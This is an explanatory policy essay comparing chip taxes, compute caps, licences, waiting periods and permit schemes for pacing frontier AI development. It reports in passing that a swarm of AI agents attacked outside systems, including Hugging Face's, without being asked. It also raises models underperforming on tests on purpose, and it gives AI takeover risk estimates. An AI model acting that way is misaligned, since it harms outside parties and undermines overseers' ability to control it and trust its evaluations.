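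Legislators base thresholds on training compute because officials can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. Irwin and colleagues describe it as a proxy for capability and risk. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that such thresholds define the frontier by what goes into a model instead of by its effects in use. OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates the problem because it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that many compute rules also assume, without demonstrating it, that the necessary controls are technically feasible.

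These requirements slow a developer only by the time its staff spend meeting them. The records they produce could be more useful, because a cap on training would need the same count of operations.

### Caps on a run and on total compute

A hard cap makes training runs above a compute threshold illegal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^22. Another would ban runs above 10^25. The other two would allow runs of up to 10^27 FLOP, with licences or monitoring from 10^25, and would also limit processing speed. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take about four months at the higher of their two speed limits, 10^20 operations a second, and more than three years at the lower, 10^19.

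Dylan Patel's figures for Anthropic's Mythos give a rough idea of how tight these ceilings are. If 200 megawatts power the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, and the chips run at 30 per cent of their maximum speed, two months of training comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The two lower ceilings would have banned that run, while a ceiling of 10^27 would allow a run three times as large. With training compute growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that ceiling in about nine months.

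A fixed ceiling on training compute limits capability less as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the ceiling in two years will be as capable as one trained with nine times as much compute today. To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the ceiling by two thirds every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a treaty that would also restrict research undermining the ceiling, such as work on general capabilities or on spreading a training run across distant clusters. Each state would verify that the others complied, partly by monitoring their chips. Officials can find a large cluster by its power use, but a better algorithm may start as an idea and a small experiment, so the research restrictions would probably be the weakest part of the treaty.

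A cap can also cover total compute. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and limit how many chips and robots they make. They auction permits to build this capacity, and companies can trade them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* likens the permits to a tax on capital, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build. Governments would choose the number of chips, and bidding would set the effective tax rate. The scheme would limit the world's compute but not each developer's, since the richest developer could still outbid everyone else.

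### Licences to train, release or buy chips

Licensing makes an activity illegal until officials approve it. *LLM Harms* (2025) describes the idea of licensing training runs above 10^26 FLOP, perhaps only after a risk assessment. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* bases its proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Above a compute threshold, developers would submit their models to outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block the release of models that posed unacceptable risks.

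A release licence protects the public from a dangerous product but hardly slows frontier development, because the developer already has the finished model and can use it in-house to build the next one. A licence to train comes early enough to slow development, but officials have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

In one popular version, the developer presents a safety case, an argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the developer must stop until it addresses their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could carry on much as before with official approval. Westover also compares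 the approach to braking only when a car gets near a cliff, which is unwise if the brakes might be weaker than the driver thinks.

Governments can also license chip purchases. In March 2026, news reports described a draft US rule that would have tied export licences to the size of the order. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes its three tiers. Orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a limited exemption, probably with checks on the customer. Larger orders would have needed US approval, and buyers might have had to disclose what the data centre was for and who would rent it. Above 200,000 chips for a single buyer, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, objected that the rule was so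 broad it looked like a way to gain leverage over allies. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March.

The draft covered only exports, so it would not have limited American developers at home. A domestic version could burden small users less than a flat chip tax does, since a hospital that wanted 500 chips would need no approval. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so officials would have to license companies that rent chips as well as those that buy them. The investment condition also resembles a tax, except that each large buyer would negotiate the amount.

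### Amodei's speed limit

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI agents had, without being asked to, attacked outside computer systems, including the AI company Hugging Face's. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

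Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a chip tax passed in 2023 would have slowed AI development too early.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns the plan into five principles for a US law but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The first three would require developers to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, submit to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth, a speed limit, would make developers wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models, and a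 government agency could extend the wait. The fifth, in Parekh's summary, would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which exempts safety and security work. It also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies.

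Waiting periods would cause only modest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, the figures are two weeks and four weeks. In the same forecasting model, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other.

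If every frontier developer adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait, it might slow the frontier about as much as a 100 per cent chip tax would during a shortage. With compute growing fourfold, such a tax delays the next frontier models by about half a month if chip supply is rigid, and by 1.8 months if the supply elasticity is 0.3.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A better algorithm helps a developer get around a compute cap, but it also lowers the loss and so brings the developer closer to a loss limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities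 for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a developer could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

### The AI Futures Project's options

Lifland and colleagues offer the US government four options, which they would mostly introduce in order of difficulty.

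The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

The second proposal would require a company to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Because a customer could use the model to generate training data and sell it back to the company, companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

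Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, so the proposal would have companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its rivals. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it. Lifland and colleagues would start with a share of about 5 per cent and raise it once the rules worked.

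The third option, an alternative to the second, would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. This is a much longer version of Amodei's wait. The fourth is the ceiling on monthly risk discussed earlier, which they consider the best option if the assessors are competent. In their example, a full-speed race carries a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and the ceiling could lower that to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China.

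The group simplified the second option in November. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping capability research at 15 per cent of a company's compute. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify each by whether it contributes to capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI progress by a year, though they doubt this would be enough to prevent a takeover.

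The simple delay formula gives nearly the same answer. The example company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capability research, so the cap would cut that research by a factor of 4.3. At fourfold annual growth, the delay is just over a year. A chip tax that reduced every use equally would need a rate of about 330 per cent to match this at an elasticity of 1, and about 3,700 per cent at 0.4. The tax would also cut customers' compute by more than three quarters, whereas the cap would increase it.

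The cap works only if companies report honestly how they use their compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the same is true of almost any limit on research inputs, including a waiting period, because a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. Dean and Larsen (2026) think, in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that strict auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company under a 15 per cent cap could spend 21 per cent on capability research, which would shorten the delay by about three months.

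How freed compute is used may matter as much as the delay, and a chip tax doesn't direct any compute to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who can ask customers to give up only a limited amount of service. In the model, if a developer takes compute from customers early on and uses it for safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, even though new capabilities arrive on the same dates. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

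### The instruments on the same tests

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts proposals into limits on inputs, safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and speed limits, and proposes using all three in sequence. A chip tax belongs with the limits on inputs. The table compares it with the main alternatives. It omits the thresholds in current law because they don't limit anything.

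| Test | Chip tax | Cap on one training run | Cap on research share | Licence to train or release | Waiting period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty about the largest run | None | High | Low | High for training, none for release | None |
| Information needed to set it | Harm per chip, and how buyers and makers respond | Size at which runs become dangerous | How much research is safe | Whether each model is safe | How long safety work takes |
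| Ease of measurement | Easy: count chips | Moderate: count operations | Hard: classify every job | Hard: test every model | Hard: trace which model did which work |
| Loss of force as algorithms improve | Partial | Rapid | Partial | Small, if tests measure capability | Small |
| Who gets scarce compute | Highest bidders | The same firms, for other work | Customers and safety researchers | Approved developers | The same firms |
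| Revenue | Large | None | None | Fees | None |
| Speed of adoption | Fairly fast | Slow | Fast if voluntary | Slow | Fastest |
| Openness to lobbying | Rate and exemptions | Size of the cap | Definition of research | Every decision | Length, and which models count |

A cap on the research share does poorly on the first test because it limits a company's total research rather than any single run. Under a 15 per cent cap, a developer with 5,000 megawatts could still use 750 megawatts for capability research, nearly four times what Mythos needed.

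The tax and the share cap each remove a proportion of compute, so better algorithms shorten the delay they cause without ending it. A ceiling on a single training run may eventually allow any capability. A waiting period can become stronger, because each day of waiting holds back more progress when AI is advancing faster. Lifland and colleagues count this in favour of their nine-month rule, since it has most effect when progress is fast and therefore risky. They find that a constant cap on research compute gains most of its time at low levels of capability, when time is less valuable; a constant tax has the same weakness. Overall, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better.

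A chip tax does a poor job of deciding who gets scarce compute. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, think any slowdown should move resources from the riskiest automated research to safety and to spreading AI's benefits. They criticize a proposed ban on data centres because it would hold back useful work along with AI research. A chip tax would do the same, though to a lesser degree.

Companies would lobby over all of these instruments, but they would mostly fight over a tax when Congress wrote or revised it, while a licensing agency would face pressure over every model. Lifland and colleagues add that corruption is easier to catch under a compute rule than under risk assessments, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Speed limits also raise the question of who should design them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that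 the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Voluntary limits can take effect quickly because they need no new law, as with Anthropic's wait, but a company can drop them whenever it likes.

### What a tax does better

A tax needs far less new administration than a licence. Faivre and Cen note that companies already know how to file and pay taxes, and governments already know how to assess, audit and collect them. An agency that tests frontier models would have to hire people whom AI companies can pay much more. The tax could also help here by funding that agency. If Nvidia absorbed a 50 per cent chip tax, one per cent of the revenue would be about $1.4 billion a year. Faivre and Cen see taxes as complementing other rules rather than replacing them.

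The tax also avoids the hardest problem in licensing, which is how to recognize a dangerous model. Officials would not need to read job logs, separate safety research from capability research or judge a safety case. An administration would therefore have little room to reward its friends. Amodei wants any power to block models to include safeguards against such favouritism.

A tax also needs only a simple majority in the US Senate if it goes through budget reconciliation. Under the Byrd rule, however, senators can strike out a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose. A tax that raises more than $100 billion a year should survive that test, but a training cap or a licence in the same bill probably would not. A tax so high that almost nobody bought chips would raise little and might also be open to challenge. The president could still veto the bill, and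 overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

Amodei argues that companies that comply with AI laws should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Companies that pay a chip tax should remain liable too, or they could treat the payment as buying immunity.

### A developer that can pay any price

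A chip tax can't stop a rich developer from doing one particular training run. The Mythos run took at most about 33 megawatt-years of compute, which comes to roughly $430 million at $13 million per megawatt-year. A 330 per cent chip tax, passed on in full, would raise the cost to $1.3 billion, just over 1 per cent of what Anthropic raised from investors in the first half of 2026. If the developer expected the model to be worth $50 billion, the tax rate would have to reach about 19,000 per cent before the run stopped being worthwhile. Nearly every other buyer would stop buying chips at a much lower rate.

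Even an infinite tax would leave developers with the chips they already have. A developer with 5,000 megawatts could put all of it into one training run for two months and use about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 25 times as much compute as Mythos and eight times the highest ceiling in the treaty proposals. The developer would owe no chip tax for this run, though it would have to turn away its customers and halt its other research.

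However, no company could afford an unlimited tax on its whole research programme. For a developer with 3,000 megawatts of research compute, the same 330 per cent tax would add about $77 billion a year to costs once it had replaced its old chips. Anthropic's $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit would cover that for less than two years. A high tax that chipmakers pass on to buyers could therefore force a rich developer to run fewer experiments, even though it could not prevent its largest training run. A government laboratory would not face this constraint, because the state would be paying the tax to itself.

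Like a tax, a cap may fail to stop a developer if the only penalty is a fine. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and the European Commission can fine one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $70 billion, 3 per cent is $2.1 billion, which it might pay for a model worth $50 billion. To stop such a company, officials would need the power to halt the training run, by ordering the data centre to shut it down or by prosecuting executives who refused.

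## Combining a tax with a cap

A tax leaves the amount of compute uncertain and a cap leaves its cost uncertain, but a well-designed combination of the two limits both errors. The standard version comes from pollution control, where *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) combines tradable permits with an upper and a lower limit on the permit price. *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty* (Christiansen and Smith, 2013) explains that this mixture does better than either policy alone if the regulator chooses the limits well.

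### Permits with a price floor and ceiling

Suppose a government issues tradable permits for 40 gigawatts of AI compute a year. It expects the 40th gigawatt to be worth $10 billion to developers, after their own costs, and to cause $10 billion of expected harm. Each further gigawatt is worth $2 billion less than the one before and causes $2 billion more harm. Demand then turns out to differ from what the government expected, and every gigawatt is equally likely to be worth $4 billion more or $4 billion less.

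| Policy | If demand is high | If demand is low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap of 40 gigawatts | 40 gigawatts, at a permit price of $14 billion | 40 gigawatts, at $6 billion |
| Tax of $10 billion per gigawatt | 42 gigawatts | 38 gigawatts |
| 40 permits, with a price floor of $8 billion and a ceiling of $12 billion | 41 gigawatts, at $12 billion | 39 gigawatts, at $8 billion |

In the last row, the government sells extra permits to anyone who will pay $12 billion and buys permits back at $8 billion. The best amounts in the two cases are 41 and 39 gigawatts, because the last gigawatt is then worth as much as the harm it causes. The cap and the tax each miss the best amount by a gigawatt in both cases, which costs $2 billion on average. Real demand could take many more than two values, so no pair of limits would produce the best amount in every case.

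A tax under a hard cap is the same scheme without the price ceiling. With a tax of $8 billion and 40 permits, developers use 39 gigawatts when demand is low. When demand is high, they use 40 and bid the permit price up to $6 billion on top of the tax. The average loss is $1 billion, half that of either policy alone. Adding the ceiling would remove this loss, but the government would have to sell developers as many extra permits as they want. If a catastrophe might begin just above 40 gigawatts, the government should leave the ceiling out.

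*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) arrives at a similar combination, "a fixed tax paired with an adaptive hard quota". The regulator adjusts the quota as it learns, and the rule is meant to work regardless of what else developers know or later learn.

Permit trading may not work well with so few frontier developers, since one could buy permits just to keep them from a rival. Christiansen and Smith study industries with too few firms for a competitive permit market. They combine a pollution tax with either a requirement to use clean technology or a subsidy for it. Firms must choose their technology before they know how much they will want to produce. Clean technology prevents the most pollution when output is high, which is also when each unit of pollution does the most damage. A flat tax gives firms no extra reason to prepare for those times. The equivalent for AI would be a chip tax plus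 safeguards that developers must build before they know how large demand will be.

### Calero's layers

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a scheme that both caps and taxes each company's annual R&D compute. Below the cap, the tax rate rises with use, and small users pay nothing. A separate cap limits any single training run, and companies with approved safety cases get a larger R&D allowance.

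Suppose, for example, that a developer using 3,000 megawatts for R&D faces a cap of 2,000. The first 500 megawatts are tax-free, and the yearly charge on each further megawatt rises steadily from zero to $20 million at the cap. The developer adds megawatts to research until the charge on the last one equals the extra value of using it for research instead of serving customers.

| Extra value of the last megawatt of research | R&D compute | Yearly tax | Delay to new models |
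| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 1,250 megawatts | $3.8 billion | 7.6 months |
| $15 million | 1,625 megawatts | $8.4 billion | 5.3 months |
| $30 million | 2,000 megawatts (the cap) | $15 billion | 3.5 months |

The delays are calculated on the assumption that compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year and that the cap and tax brackets rise at the same pace. If a breakthrough makes research more valuable, the developer moves down the table until it reaches the cap. The cap therefore addresses a weakness of a plain tax, which would let research keep growing just as it became more dangerous.

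Calero uses the R&D cap for sudden dangers and the tax for harms that grow smoothly. The cap also limits how fast capabilities grow, which gives evaluators time to catch a dangerous ability as it emerges.

The cap on single runs is a backstop, because R&D limits work slowly and a company could put its whole allowance into one model. In the example, 2,000 megawatts for a year provides roughly 2 × 10^28 FLOP, about 60 times the estimate for Anthropic's Mythos. A huge run is also harder to disguise as inference than thousands of small jobs.

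The larger allowance for safety cases gives companies a commercial reason to invest in safety. At $10 million per megawatt, permission to use 500 more megawatts would be worth $5 billion a year. That could pay for a lot of safety research, but it would also put heavy pressure on whoever approves the cases. If Westover is right that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a dangerous model, this layer should be added last.

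*Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) finds that the price of pollution should rise more steeply with a firm's emissions when there is more uncertainty about the industry's overall costs, and less steeply when firms differ in ways the regulator can observe. A rising price makes a large firm pay more than a small one for its last unit, even if both units do the same harm. Unexpected changes in costs mostly affect all AI developers together, which favours a steep tax schedule, but the developers' obvious differences in size favour a flatter one.

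Calero also concedes that limits on each company may not slow the field much if developers learn from published research and from one another, so the field as a whole might need a cap too. Another objection is that creating the power to slow AI could be "like handing the government a hammer", which officials would then use even where another tool was better. Calero sees this as a reason to wait, but also sees a case for starting with a weak version, which would be easier to pass and could be tightened later.

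The scheme handles unemployment separately, through a tax on AI use that rises with a model's capability. This tax can't be set too high, because companies would switch to freely downloadable models.

A chip tax could replace the tax on R&D compute until officials can audit research. It would also raise the price of the compute that customers use, but officials wouldn't need job records to collect it. The cap on single runs would address the tax's main weakness, which is that a rich developer can pay almost any price for one model.

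### Trading compute permits

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, a January 2026 proposal by Bornstein and Bedi, would have companies trade yearly allowances of power, for instance in units of one megawatt, that they could use only to serve customers. It would not limit frontier training. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all AI computing would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They aim to make AI more efficient, help small companies compete and reduce emissions.

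In their model, a company weighs better performance against the cost of computing. If an operation costs *a* and an allowance for it trades at *b*, the company uses

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

operations, where *k* measures how quickly more computing stops improving performance. A tax of *b* per operation would give exactly the same result. With k = 1 and an allowance that costs as much as the computing itself, the company does 29 per cent less computing. Receiving more free allowances makes it richer without changing how much computing it does.

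This result depends on each company's free allowances being fixed, but the proposal would tie them to how much computing the company does. Suppose the benchmark, as in some carbon markets, is 90 per cent of what an average company needs for the same work, measured here in power. An average company that uses 100 megawatts gets 90 allowances and buys 10. If it doubles its computing, it gets 180 and buys 20. It therefore pays only a tenth of the allowance price for each megawatt it adds, and the incentive to use less compute mostly disappears.

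The scheme could even speed up frontier research. A developer that learned to serve its customers with fewer chips could move the spare ones to training, which needs no allowances.

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes applying permits to high-stakes training runs instead. A regulator would cap the total compute for such runs and use independent evaluations to adjust each developer's permit requirement for risk. If a developer with strong safeguards needed half a permit per unit of compute and one with weak safeguards needed two, 100 permits would cover 200 units for the first and 50 for the second. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules.

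Risk weights partly address the problem that a unit of compute is more dangerous at a frontier developer than at a start-up. Suppose a start-up needs one permit per unit and a frontier developer needs four. If the start-up sells the developer 100 permits, the developer can use only 25 more units. The sale leaves the danger unchanged if the developer's compute is four times as dangerous, but if it is 40 times as dangerous, the danger from those permits rises tenfold. Nobody can measure this ratio well, and it would change whenever a follower caught up. Christoph acknowledges that "Compute is not harm" and that developers might split up their runs to stay below the threshold.

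The European Union issued too many permits in the carbon market it launched in 2005. The price crashed, and critics called the scheme a failure. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. A compute cap could easily be too loose as well, because frontier compute is hard to forecast. A chip tax would then act as a price floor, since developers would still pay the tax even if the permits became worthless.

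### Schedules, indexes and triggers

A fixed tax rate sets AI development back once but does not slow its growth after that, so a lasting slowdown requires a rate that rises steeply every year. The right rate also changes with the technology. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that even for taxes meant to share AI's gains among workers, the best rate depends on how productive AI has become.

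The simplest approach is to publish a schedule of rates in advance. Calero suggests a planned path on which the restrictions tighten or loosen unless someone overrides them. Chip makers decide on factories years ahead, so a published schedule could influence those decisions before the higher rates took effect. But it would commit the government to an old forecast of AI progress.

An index adjusts the tax rate, t, in response to actual sales. Suppose a law aims for the computing power of chips sold to double each year, but it triples. Sales are then 1.5 times the target, and 1+t has to rise by a factor of 1.5^(1/ε), where ε is the effective elasticity. Starting from 50 per cent, the rate rises to 125 per cent if the elasticity is 1 and to about 240 per cent if it is 0.5. If the elasticity is 0.08, as in a shortage, the rate rises to nearly 24,000 per cent. An index therefore needs a maximum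 rate, with a cap that applies once the tax reaches it.

Governments can index thresholds too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that would rise over time, so that only a few frontier systems faced extra scrutiny. A tax-free allowance could rise in the same way. This would protect small companies, but it would also exempt models that were at the frontier a year or two earlier, which don't become safer when newer models overtake them.

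A trigger changes the rules when a measurement crosses a set level. Calero proposes automatic circuit-breakers because officials may decide too slowly. Possible measurements include how much AI speeds up a company's research, how much of its compute runs AI systems doing research, and how fast scores rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall AI capability. Lifland and colleagues would use such measurements to adjust limits on research compute. They warn that companies might make their models underperform in tests on purpose, but think auditors could probably detect this, for example by training the model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

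A chip tax works too slowly to be worth triggering in an emergency, because it affects only new purchases. If a developer's compute is growing fourfold a year and a higher tax suddenly halves its chip purchases, three months later it will have only 15 per cent less compute than it would otherwise have had. In Gan's scenario, most of the danger could fall within those three months. A cap on research compute could take effect at once, since it applies to chips that are already running. It therefore makes sense to change the tax on a schedule and use emergency triggers for the cap.

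Some theoretical work supports adjusting the cap over time rather than the tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a technology whose dangers people discover partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting. Scaling up can do irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. They find that an adaptive limit on how much the technology can grow in each period gives the best worst-case result. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would still want to follow later.

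### A wage rule with another signal

In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell propose protecting workers with a rule that automatically taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidizes it when real wages rise. People disagree over whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive, and in their model a fixed tax that suits one outcome does great damage under the other. The self-adjusting rule is the only policy they compare that leaves society better off in both cases, so they argue that supporters and opponents of faster AI should both accept it in advance.

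The proposal would apply the rule through a national sales tax on AI use and have an independent labour-market body measure the effect on wages or unemployment. A tax meant to slow the frontier could keep this structure but would need to be tied to a measure other than wages or unemployment.

| Part of the rule | Choi and Connell's version | A version for frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | Real wages, or unemployment caused by AI | Dangerous abilities that developers can't yet control |
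| Rate rises when | Wages fall | Models gain such abilities faster than safety research deals with them |
| Rate falls when | Wages rise | Developers pass the matching safety tests |
| What it taxes | Sales of AI services | Chips or R&D compute |
| Who measures | A labour-market body | An independent testing body |

For example, the rate could start at 50 per cent and rise by 25 points for each dangerous ability that models have shown and that has no reliable safeguard. Four such abilities would bring it to 150 per cent. Basing the rate on capability alone would be simpler, but the tax would then rise even when safety research was keeping up.

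Wages are a better signal than safety tests for two reasons. First, they measure the harm itself, and a government can respond after they fall, whereas a tax meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe has to respond to warning signs. Second, a single company can do little to distort national wage figures, but a developer can considerably influence how its own model performs in a test. The subsidy also fits frontier AI poorly. The tax rate could fall to zero if every safety test went well, but paying developers to buy more chips would encourage them to race towards abilities that nobody has tested.

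### Who could change the rate in time

Congress could not keep such a rate up to date by passing new laws. If compute grows fourfold a year, an amendment that takes a year to pass will apply to four times as much compute as there was when it was drafted. Roberts and Spence, in a passage about pollution that Christiansen and Smith quote, similarly reject the idea that a government can "feel out" the best policy by repeatedly revising it.

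The combination is also harder to pass than a tax alone. The cap probably could not go into the same budget reconciliation bill, so it would have to pass as a separate bill with enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

Congress could instead write the formula and the maximum rate into law once and have an agency only measure the signal. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology recommends this kind of contingent law for AI, with sliding scales and triggers that take effect automatically. Companies would still lobby the agency, but about a test result rather than the whole tax.

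The agency would need much more money than the government now spends on testing AI. Faivre and Cen report that the 2026 budget provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models. If Nvidia absorbed a 50 per cent chip tax, one per cent of the tax revenue would be about 140 times that amount, though the law would have to reserve the money for the agency.

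Some auditing may begin without a new law. On 29 September, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Its audits could still help officials learn which measurements are reliable enough to use when adjusting a tax rate.

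Frequent adjustment may matter less than it seems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares rules that fix the shares of compute for research, safety and customers. Gan finds that a rule chosen before anyone knows how well safety research works does nearly as well as one chosen afterwards, except when safety research also makes models more capable. That exception could be common, since Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix safety and capabilities work.
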